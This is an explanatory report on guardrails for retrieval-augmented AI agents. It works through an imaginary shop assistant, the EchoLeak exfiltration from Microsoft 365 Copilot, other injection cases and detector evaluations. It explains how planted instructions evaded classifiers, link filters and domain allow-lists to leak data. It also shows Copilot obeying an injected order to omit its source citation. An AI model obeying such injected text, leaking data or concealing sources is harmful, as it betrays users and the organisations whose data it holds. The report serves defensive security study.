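# Guardrails for retrieval-augmented AI agents: input sanitising, personal-data redaction and citation requirements

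## How a retrieval-augmented agent works and where its guardrails sit

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a large language model documents to answer from, so that it doesn't rely only on its training. When someone asks a question, software searches a store of documents and passes the pieces that look most relevant to the model with the question. The method suits organisations whose information changes often or never appeared in any training data, because they can update the store without retraining the model. A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that works this way and may also call tools, for example to look up an order, send a message or edit a record.

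Much of the risk comes from the retrieved documents. They may be false or private, and an attacker may have written some of them. Developers therefore add guardrails, which are checks separate from the model that block, alter or flag its inputs and outputs. Three that often appear together are sanitising inputs, redacting personal data from outputs, and requiring each claim in the answer to cite a source. Personal data, often called personally identifiable information (PII), is information that identifies someone, alone or in combination with other information. Redaction replaces it with a placeholder or vaguer wording.

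### One request, step by step

An imaginary shop has a support assistant that answers questions using the shop's policies and its archive of support tickets. Anyone can open a ticket, customer or not. The assistant has one tool, which posts a reply on a ticket. A customer asks whether she can still get a refund for a kettle that arrived three weeks ago.

Before the user asks a question, software cuts every document into short passages for retrieval and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) sets out the remaining steps formally. The system embeds the question *q* in the same way. A retriever *R* compares its embedding with those in the knowledge base *D* and returns the closest matches, *P* = *R*(*q*, *D*). The language model *G* produces the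 answer from the question and those passages, *y* = *G*(*q*, *P*).

In this basic form the retriever ranks by similarity alone. Truth, authorship and confidentiality play no part in the score. For the kettle question it returns:

- Passage 1, the refund policy, which allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery.
- Passage 2, an old ticket about a refund, with another customer's name and phone number in it.
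- Passage 3, a ticket from an outsider who has never bought anything. It too concerns a refund, and it contains an instruction to the assistant.

Software next assembles the context, the full text that the model will process. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as a separate point of attack. A model's context has a maximum length, so the software has to select, order and trim the passages. A misleading passage can therefore displace a sound one, even when each looks harmless alone.

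The model then generates either an answer or a tool call, which is a request that ordinary software carries out for the model. The result goes back into the context as more text, and the model continues from there. At the end, the application displays the answer. Displaying it can also send data out, because a chat window that loads an image contacts whatever server hosts it.

### Why a passage can act as an instruction

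Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the three passages as one sequence of tokens. Developers use role tags to mark which parts come from the operator, the user, a tool or the model. The model should treat tool output as information and never as instructions, but it learns to follow the tags only through training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

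Older technologies also mixed commands with data, and engineers found ways to separate them. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, writes that telephone networks once carried control tones and voices on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel. In SQL injection, a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the text separately from the command, so that the database never executes it.

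In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get such a fix. David C points out that a database engine handles commands and data differently by design, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. On this view, the model is an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks.

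In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Probes are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. The researchers trained them on identical web text inside different role tags, so that only the tags could separate the classes, then applied them to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, so the style of the text outweighed its tags. The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

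Models do seem to carry some information about which text is an instruction, at least in controlled sentences, so Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model is probably too strong. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports a test that independently varied whether a command was to be carried out or was merely data, and whether it was in quotation marks. A classifier trained on one pairing and tested on the reverse still distinguished instructions from data, scoring about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only the format scored 0.51. This information is of little use to an operator unless it also governs what the model does.

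### Four threats

In **direct injection**, the attacker is the user, who tries to override the operator's rules by typing text into the question box.

**Indirect prompt injection** is an instruction planted in content that the model will process, by someone other than its user or operator. The attacker needs no access to the assistant itself. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a case from their security testing at the Dutch bank Bunq. They sent a customer account €0.02 and put an instruction in the transfer description. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description, and the planted text could turn its reply into a phishing message. The design treated text in the bank's database as if the bank had written it, but a stranger had written this description. Passage 3 exploits the same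 assumption.

**Knowledge poisoning** plants false statements instead of instructions. If the outsider's ticket had said that the shop refunds any purchase within a year, the assistant could have repeated this without breaking any of its rules, and a detector that looks for instructions would have missed it. Palanisamy and colleagues stress that the poison stays in the knowledge base, ready to be retrieved for any user with a matching question, until someone finds and removes it. Arzanipour and colleagues formally define an attack as successful once the retriever returns at least one poisoned document. This standard is generous to the attacker, since the model may still answer correctly from the other passages.

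**Extraction by a user** happens when the person asking obtains data they have no right to see, and it needs no planted text. The retriever searches the whole store regardless of who is asking, so this can happen even by accident. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that answers a general question about radiation therapy with details from a patient's file. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns developers that answers can expose sensitive data to unauthorised users if nobody sanitised it before it entered the store. Passage 2 creates this risk in the shop.

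The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks such risks in a yearly list. The 2026 edition, given in full in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, puts prompt injection of both kinds first, disclosure of sensitive information second and poisoning fifth. Injection ranks first because of practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten if the ranking used recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection.

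### The lethal trifecta

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the system's capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. The shop's assistant has all three through its ticket archive, open ticket form and reply tool. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, known as exfiltration.

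The outward route is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, September 2026) describes weaknesses through which an injected instruction could send customer records out of Salesforce's agents using DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Few people would think of an address lookup as a way for an agent to send a message. Willison notes that vendors usually respond to such reports by closing the particular route. The model remains as open to injected instructions as before, and a customer who connects a new tool may open another route.

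Willison (2025) describes a close precedent for the shop's case, a proof of concept by the security company Cato Networks against software from Atlassian, which makes a widely used ticketing system. An outsider filed a support ticket, an employee's AI assistant processed it with the employee's privileges, and internal data ended up in the outsider's ticket.

The trifecta tests whether an agent can be used to steal data, but an agent that lacks one of its three elements can still do harm. The Bunq attack misled the account holder inside the bank's own app. Poisoning requires neither access to private data nor a way to send data out.

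### What each guardrail can observe

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, lists five places for a check: the user's input, retrieved passages, the course of the conversation, tool calls and the output. Input and output checks are the most common. The three guardrails in this report fit into these places as follows, with two possible positions each for sanitising and redaction.

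| Guardrail | Position | What it can examine | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitising the question | Before retrieval | The user's message | Every retrieved passage |
| Sanitising passages | Before the context is complete | The text of each passage | Whether a plain statement is true |
| Redacting passages | Before the model processes them | Personal data in the passages | Data that a tool fetches later |
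| Redacting the answer | Between generation and display | The finished answer | Data that a tool call has already sent |
| Requiring citations | In the operator's instructions, with a check on the answer | Each claim and the passage it cites | Whether the cited passage is true |

A filter on the question therefore offers no protection against indirect injection. Even a perfect filter would let the kettle question through, because it is harmless, and passage 3 enters afterwards without going through the filter. Commercial products have this gap too. AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* states that guardrails apply only to the input and the generated response, not to the references retrieved at runtime. A reference design in AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* similarly checks the prompt, retrieves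 and generates, then checks the answer. A developer who switches on "guardrails" in such a system could easily believe that they cover the retrieved documents.

Other products do offer a check in the middle. Microsoft distinguishes attacks by users from attacks in documents, and its Prompt Shields service can scan tool responses for document attacks if the developer selects that scan point. Experiments are needed to show how well such detectors work.

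### Two rates

Measuring a guardrail requires two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guardrail wrongly blocks or alters. Both are needed because a guardrail can bring the first to zero by blocking everything, or the second to zero by letting everything through unchanged.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports attack success rates for the models themselves. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Even the lowest rate offers limited protection, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, 200 of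 them at 0.5% each would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). For the same reason, Willison distrusts guardrail products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

False positives matter because attacks are rare among ordinary documents. Suppose one passage in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages. Among a million passages, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless passages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Microsoft advises customers with too many false alarms to log detections instead of blocking, or to exempt trusted sources from scanning. Exempting sources needs care in a system like the shop's, because strangers write part of the internal ticket archive.

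### The refund request with no guardrails

Suppose the shop has installed none of these checks. The application passes the model the operator's instructions, the kettle question and all three passages unchanged. Passage 3 contains an instruction to put customers' contact details in a reply on the outsider's ticket. Suppose the model follows it, as every model in the competition did at least occasionally.

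The model issues a tool call containing the name and phone number from passage 2. The ticketing software executes the call because the assistant has permission to post replies, and the outsider can now read another customer's details. The model then answers the question about the kettle, correctly saying that the customer has nine days left to claim her refund. Without any instruction from an attacker, it adds that another customer recently got her money back in a similar case, and includes that customer's name and number from the old ticket.

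The answer cites no sources, so the customer cannot tell which part comes from the shop's policy and which from somebody's ticket. Her chat window doesn't show that the assistant has also posted a reply elsewhere.

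## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing a single employee. Unlike the imaginary shop, Copilot already had several guardrails. It is an office assistant that answers an employee's questions from the mailbox, files, internal sites and chats that the employee can open. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, so strangers can add text to its sources through the mailbox, just as they can through the shop's ticket form.

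Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline from public material. Microsoft made initial repairs by April, deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the attack. Customers had nothing to install. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had fixed the problem before it affected customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment included in the vulnerability's entry at GCVE (2025), a public database. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders have few means of checking either claim.

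The same entry holds two severity scores. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Both scores are for an attack that needs no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because it also judged that the harm crossed from one security domain into another, which adds 1.1 points under the standard scoring formula, and that the attack could alter data slightly, which adds 0.7. The national database included neither in its score.

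### How the data got out

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot about an ordinary work matter, the retriever returns part of the email along with internal documents. The instructions tell the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. The server can record the full address of every request it receives, so the attacker has the data as soon as anything requests that address.

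The attacker can't know what the employee will ask, so Aim Labs wrote a long email that touched on many topics employees ask about. Since software embeds each passage separately, such an email has many chances to match a question.

Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, although they must ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. The attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

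### Three guardrails and their assumptions

The first guardrail was a classifier that screened incoming text for planted instructions. Aim Labs got past it by writing the email as though to the employee, with no mention of AI. The classifier relied on instructions for a machine looking different from instructions for a person. Business email is full of requests to look things up and pass them on, so a filter that blocked all of these would block much of the mail. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real attacks to train such classifiers, and that these are scarce.

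The next guardrail removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, so that an employee could not click on one that carried data. But Markdown, the notation the model uses to format its answers, has several ways to write the same link, and the filter matched only some of them. To work reliably, the filter had to recognise every form of link that the software displaying the answer recognised.

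The attack now worked, but only if the user clicked a link. The researchers removed this step by having the model produce an image instead. A browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page, and an image's address can carry data just as a link's can.

Microsoft also had a guardrail against this, a content security policy, which is sent with a web page and lists the domains from which the browser may load material. The attacker's domain was not on Copilot's list, but several of Microsoft's own were, and some services on those domains will fetch an outside address on request. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server, which the policy did not restrict, contacted the attacker. Aim Labs found one such service in SharePoint, where the victim first had to accept an invitation, and another in Teams that required no action from the victim.

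A month after the disclosure, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and tries to design its systems so that even a successful injection does no harm. The preference is sound, but the link filter and the domain list were already fixed rules. Such rules stop only the attacks they cover, and an attacker who finds a gap can use it every time.

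Lists of allowed domains have continued to fail. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described a since-fixed attack on Copilot's enterprise search that used Bing, an allowed service, to fetch the attacker's address. Willison has collected similar cases from other companies. The email assistant Superhuman accepted images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, which can store whatever a request submits to them. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so the researchers registered it themselves. A developer would have to know everything that anyone can do through a domain before adding it to such a list, and keep checking afterwards.

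### What the sources concealed

Copilot can cite the emails and documents behind an answer, which might have warned the employee that a stranger's message was among them. To prevent this, the attacker used compliance as a pretext and included an instruction never to refer to the email, which Copilot followed. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

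The attacker could suppress the source because the citations depended on what the model wrote. An instruction to cite sources is text in the context, and other text there can override it. If the application had built the source list from its own record of the passages it placed in the context, the list would have included the outside email regardless of the model's output. Such a list shows only what the model received, which may be more than it used.

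The link that carried the stolen data looked like a reference. Employees expect answers to link to supporting documents, so one more link with an innocuous label would hardly stand out. An operator who requires a link for every claim therefore makes the attack easier to hide, unless the design limits what a link can contain.

### Building citation links in code

A web address can carry data to whoever runs the server. If the model can freely write 100 characters of an address, choosing each from 64 possibilities, those characters can carry 600 bits (100 × log₂ 64), enough for 75 characters of ordinary text. If the model can instead only give the number of one of ten retrieved passages, and code looks up the address, its choice carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If all ten addresses lead to the company's own servers, and those servers don't pass requests on, the attacker doesn't receive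 those bits either.

**Code should therefore build citation links from internal document identifiers, never from an address the model writes.** The model marks a claim with a passage number. Code then checks that the passage was in the context for this request, finds the document's internal address and inserts the link. A citation to an outside email links to the copy in the employee's mailbox, not to any website the email mentions. Code also removes every other link and image from the answer.

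The removal has to happen before any part of the answer reaches the browser. In SearchLeak, Copilot turned active formatting into harmless text only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

Anthropic applies a related rule to the tool its assistant Claude uses to open web pages. According to Willison, the tool accepts addresses that the user typed or a search returned, but refuses those that the model composed. It also used to accept links on pages it had already opened, which Ayush Paul exploited while testing the design. Paul's site offered Claude a set of links at each step, and the sequence Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. A choice among 26 letters carries about 4.7 bits, so a few dozen choices were enough. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on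 pages it has opened. Citations that link to outside websites therefore remain risky even when code builds the links, because an attacker who owns several of the sites can learn something from which link the model chose.

The rule also doesn't stop data from leaking through routes other than the displayed answer. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened those emails, images in them could send data out.

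### Whether redaction would have helped

Redacting personal data would have protected only part of what EchoLeak could expose. The planted instructions were to return whatever was most sensitive, which in a company may be a takeover plan, unpublished earnings or a password. A filter for names, phone numbers and identity numbers could redact every one of them and still let the price of an acquisition through.

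Even for personal data, how well redaction worked would have depended largely on where it took place. A filter on the finished answer would have had to check image URLs as well as the visible text, and recognise data the model had encoded. Redacting passages before the model processes them avoids both difficulties, since the model can't leak a phone number it never received. But if this also removed the identities of senders and recipients, an email assistant would be of little use.

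Reddy and Gujral recommend scanning answers for credentials and personal data. However, they rate monitoring outgoing traffic for personal data and suspicious addresses as failing against the zero-click leak in their table of defences. The table is theoretical because they ran no experiments, but their reasoning on this point fits the case.

### Proposed mitigations and their cost

Most of the proposed measures restrict the assistant. The table below draws on Reddy and Gujral's proposals and, for sensitivity labels, on Microsoft's account.

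| Measure | What it would interrupt | Cost in function |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones | The email entering the context | Answers omit relevant messages from customers and suppliers |
| Removing links and images from incoming outside text | The attacker's address reaching the model | Summaries lose legitimate links too |
| Allowing only the few domains the application needs | The browser's request | Outside images don't appear |
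| Asking the user before any outside request | The request itself | Interruptions, and approvals given out of habit |
| Keeping files with sensitivity labels away from Copilot | Secrets entering the context | Copilot can't summarise those files |

Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications, but they concede that Copilot may then ignore relevant information. Microsoft acknowledges that requiring a person to approve each action worsens the user's experience, as in Outlook, where Copilot drafts an email but the user must send it. The other drawbacks in the table follow from how the measures work, and nobody has measured them for Copilot.

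It is also unclear how much protection each measure would provide. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. But in their table, they mark defaulting to internal sources as failing against the zero-click leak. A default leaves a gap because users will sometimes ask about outside emails, which brings the attacker's text back into the context. Measures that control network requests directly, such as a strict domain list, do better in the table.

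### Earlier attacks and later ones

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* called the discovery a "world first". Ravia made the more careful claim that no earlier attack on a widely used AI product could leak unrestricted data without requiring specific user behaviour. According to Ravia, earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or could leak only limited data.

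The channel EchoLeak used was already familiar. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a leak through images in another Microsoft product, and mentions that Microsoft had fixed the same weakness in Bing Chat and Anthropic in Claude. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak turned a largely theoretical risk into a practical one. Researchers showed that the attack worked against a commercial product with its guardrails on, though, as in the earlier cases, there were no known victims.

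The pattern continued in 2026 with Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for its ticketing system Jira and its document system Confluence. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and opens it, which sends the data to the attacker. Nothing prevented Rovo from opening an address it had composed itself. Switching off web search didn't help, because the tool that opens search results remained available.

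PromptArmor describes the Rovo attack as zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) disputes the label because the victim has to give Rovo the poisoned file and make a request. It reports no confirmed fix as of 8 August 2026. A month earlier, Atlassian had fixed a separate flaw that required a click on a malicious link.

Another attack from 2026 alters reports rather than sending data out. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post on Håkon Måløy's blog En Klype Salt, describes hidden instructions in a document that an employee gives to Copilot in Word as source material. Copilot changes figures in the report it is drafting and copies the instructions into the new file. When a colleague later drafts from that report, the attack can repeat without the original document.

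This weakens the proposal to answer only from internal sources. Once copied, the attacker's text sits in a report that a colleague wrote and shared, so a check on the author would let it through. A reader who followed a citation would also find an internal document that looks trustworthy.

Microsoft first tried to fix the problem in April with a new editing feature. It stopped the original wording of the attack, but Måløy succeeded with a different task within a week. In July, Microsoft tried a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later Måløy reproduced the attack with GPT-5.6, an even newer model, and on 28 July published a general description that left out the instructions. No robust fix was available at that time.

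The phishing message that researchers planted at Bunq through a payment description didn't need any data to leave either. A rule on citation links could have blocked a malicious link in the reply, but not the false message around it. Bunq already had guardrails. Vissers and Van hamme show that a detector caught a crude injection with high confidence, but a carefully written one was hard to tell from an ordinary payment description. They discussed remedies with Bunq, including restricting outbound links and leaving payment descriptions out of the model's context when they aren't needed. They then confirmed with the bank that its changes had fixed the vulnerability.

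## Screening retrieved documents: a test of injection detectors in a full pipeline

Bunq's detector is a form of input sanitising, which means cleaning, blocking or marking text before the model acts on it. Methods range from deleting invisible characters to retraining the model, and many systems combine several. Each method relies on some difference between an attack and ordinary text, so an attack without that difference gets through.

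### Methods of sanitising

Sanitising usually starts with normalisation, which reduces a document to the text a reader would see. A web page also holds comments, metadata and elements that browsers don't display, and software that extracts text for a knowledge base may keep all of it. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't show. Deleting those parts removes those hidden instructions without having to detect them.

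Characters need similar treatment because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has several codes for what looks like one letter, and some characters are invisible. Normalising software converts the variants to a standard form and deletes invisible characters. It keeps some of them because Persian and several Indian scripts need them for correct spelling. In the imaginary shop, this would not affect passage 3 if the outsider had typed the instruction into the ticket as an ordinary sentence.

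Pattern matching compares the cleaned text with a list of suspicious phrases. It takes less than a millisecond, and the operator can see exactly why it blocked something. In a test by Rai, such a filter caught 68.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 12.9% of harmless passages. An attacker can get past it by rewording the instruction, and it also flags security manuals that quote typical attacks.

A classifier replaces the list with a small model trained on labelled examples, so it can recognise wordings that nobody listed. It scores each passage, and the operator sets the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless text. The classifier still depends on new attacks resembling its training examples, the assumption that failed in EchoLeak.

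A second model can also rewrite each passage, or extract only the facts relevant to the question. Rewriting tends to break attacks that need an exact string of characters. But an instruction in ordinary language may survive a paraphrase, and the attack may work on the second model, which has to process the same text. Citations also become harder to check, because the answer is based on wording that doesn't appear in the source.

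Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, leaves the passage in the context but marks where it came from. The software puts delimiters around the passage, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole text. The operator instructs the model never to obey anything marked this way. An attacker may be able to imitate a delimiter, but a character inserted between all the words is harder to escape. Encoding separates the text most clearly but requires a model that can decode it without mistakes. Rai points out that such defences still rely on the model to separate data from instructions.

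Model developers can train that separation directly by building examples in which a retrieved document or tool result contradicts the operator or the user, and rewarding the model for following the higher-ranking source. Operators get this protection without installing anything, but they can't inspect it, and it makes attacks less likely to succeed without preventing them all.

None of these methods catch false statements, such as a ticket that misstates the shop's refund policy. Rai took a detector trained to find planted instructions and tested it on PoisonedRAG, a public collection of invented passages that give wrong answers to factual questions. It flagged 2 of 300 passages (0.7%). The same small model had flagged 14.3% of them before this training, so training it to spot instructions probably made it less likely to flag other text.

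### Attacks that must first be retrieved

Many injection tests give the attacker's document straight to the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a full pipeline, in which the system might never select the document. The attacker was a seller who edits a product's description so that a shopping assistant recommends it. The attack doesn't steal data, but the planted text enters the context in the same way as passage 3.

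The researchers took their queries from a public collection of Amazon product searches. For each query, a retriever ranked the products by matching keywords or comparing embeddings. A reranker, a language model that sorts results by relevance, reordered the top ten and passed on the best five. The generator, the model that writes the answer, then recommended three of those. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, served as both reranker and generator. The experiment used 200 queries for each type of retriever, with 55 in both sets, for a total of 345 different queries.

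In each case the researchers attacked a product that the reranker had placed sixth or tenth. Only the top five reached the generator, so without an attack it would never have recommended these products. They compared seven attacks:

- One added a fixed instruction to the description.
- Three used a language model to write and revise the planted text. Two of these produced persuasive copy in the style of a review or of buying advice.
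- Three computed strings of characters mathematically, with full access to the model's weights.

For products that started in tenth place, retrieval alone removed about a fifth of the edited descriptions. It removed those with the fixed instruction most often, 41% of the time, because the added text had little to do with the shopper's query and diluted the relevant words. It removed the copy written as buying advice only 5% of the time.

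The reranker was less useful as a filter. When the researchers guaranteed that the edited description would be retrieved, adding a reranker raised the attack's average success rate by 16.5 percentage points. If the reranker is a language model, the attack can manipulate it into moving the product up the list. Passing on only the top five products reduced that increase by 4.6 points.

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the threat. This holds for the fixed instruction, which succeeded 44% of the time with guaranteed retrieval and 15% in the full pipeline. It applies less to the computed strings, which succeeded only about 2% of the time even with guaranteed retrieval. The buying advice succeeded slightly more often in the full pipeline (54%) than with guaranteed retrieval (50%), because its text matched the query closely and the retriever therefore ranked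 it higher. For products that started in sixth place, the two persuasive attacks succeeded 66% and 70% of the time.

Retrieval therefore stops attackers who ignore it. Aim Labs took it into account in EchoLeak by covering many topics in one email.

### What the guards caught

Yin and colleagues tested three guards as their developers supply them. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard screen text for harmful content in general. Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, is far smaller and looks specifically for injection and similar attacks. The researchers scored each guard by F1, which combines recall, the share of attacks it catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

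F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows how each attack fared in the pipeline from tenth place, averaged over the two types of retriever. The F1 scores come from a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean documents. The last column is for a version of Prompt Guard that the researchers trained further.

| Attack | Planted text | Still retrieved | Recommended | Prompt Guard, F1 | After further training, F1 |
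|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | Persuasive buying advice | 95% | 54% | 0.0% | 98.6% |
| CORE-review | Persuasive review | 92% | 47% | 0.5% | 98.1% |
| TAP | Instructions revised by trial and error | 88% | 40% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| IOA | Fixed instruction | 59% | 15% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| RAF | Computed string | 77% | 2% | 1.0% | 90.4% |
| SRP | Computed string | 77% | 1% | 5.8% | 98.4% |
| STS | Computed string | 71% | 1% | 80.6% | 98.6% |

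Prompt Guard did well only on IOA and STS, which contain explicit signs of an injection. It raised no false alarms, so its F1 scores of 95.6% and 80.6% mean that it caught about 92% of the IOA attacks and 68% of the STS attacks. But these attacks seldom worked in the full pipeline. All three guards missed almost every instance of the two persuasive attacks, which worked about half the time. Llama Guard did best against them with an F1 of 11.3%, but it caught only about 6%, and more than half of its alarms were false.

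Calling this a failure of injection detection may be a little harsh. The persuasive copy reads like ordinary marketing, which makes it close to knowledge poisoning, and a glowing product review contains little that Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard would classify as harmful. But the assistant still recommends what the attacker wants, just as it would after a successful injection, so the result is the same for the operator. Attacks outside the laboratory may be moving in this direction too. The security company Penligent cites March 2026 guidance from OpenAI that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people through plausible requests) more than crude commands.

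For the last column, Yin and colleagues trained Prompt Guard on attacked and clean documents from 104 of the 345 queries and kept half of the 345 for testing. Its average F1 was 96.9%, which they take as evidence that the attacks share a pattern a small model can easily learn. But all seven attacks were in the training data, so the test measures how well the guard recognises new examples of attacks it already knows. That ability is useful against an attacker who copies a published method. Operators would learn more about unfamiliar attacks from a test that left one method out of the training data, or one in which an attacker tried to get past the trained guard.

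### Why so many alarms are wrong

A balanced test also makes a guard look better than it will in use, where most documents are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked passages and misfires on 10% of clean ones. Among 100 passages of which 10 are attacked, it correctly flags 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. That makes 18 flags, half of them wrong. The same detector looks much better or much worse with a different mix:

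| Attacked passages per 100 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 92% |

In general, if a share *p* of passages is attacked, and the detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]. When attacks are rare, this share depends much more on *f* than on *r*. In the last row, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only 0.1 correct flags and leave the 9.9 wrong flags unchanged.

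Yin and colleagues measured this effect by running the guards on the ten reranked products for each query, at most one of which was attacked. With roughly one attacked document to nine clean ones, the average F1 of their trained guard fell from 96.9% to 81.2%, and about 29% of its alarms were false, compared with about 3% in the balanced test.

They attribute the increase to the mix of documents rather than to the guard over-firing on clean text, and their figures largely support this. For CORE-reason, 2.7% of alarms were wrong in the balanced test, which implies that the guard wrongly flagged about 2.8% of clean documents. At that rate, 20% of alarms would be wrong with nine clean documents for every attacked one. The measured figure was 25%, which implies that the guard wrongly flagged about 3.7% of the pipeline's clean documents, so it also did slightly worse on those.

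Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many searches, because each search involves many documents. If the system dropped everything the guard flagged, and false alarms were independent, about 29% of searches would lose at least one harmless product from the top ten (1 − 0.963⁹) without the shopper knowing.

One attacked document in ten is also far more than most operators should expect. The web survey that Rai cites found planted instructions on about one page in 100,000. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 2.6% of harmless pages, as Rai's own did, would raise about 2,600 false alarms for every real attack. The survey probably missed some attacks, and a company that attackers deliberately target will face more. Even so, an operator of a large document store can't have a person review every flag. The software has to delete, quarantine or mark flagged passages automatically, and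 the operator has to accept losing some harmless text.

### Guards that process more than one text

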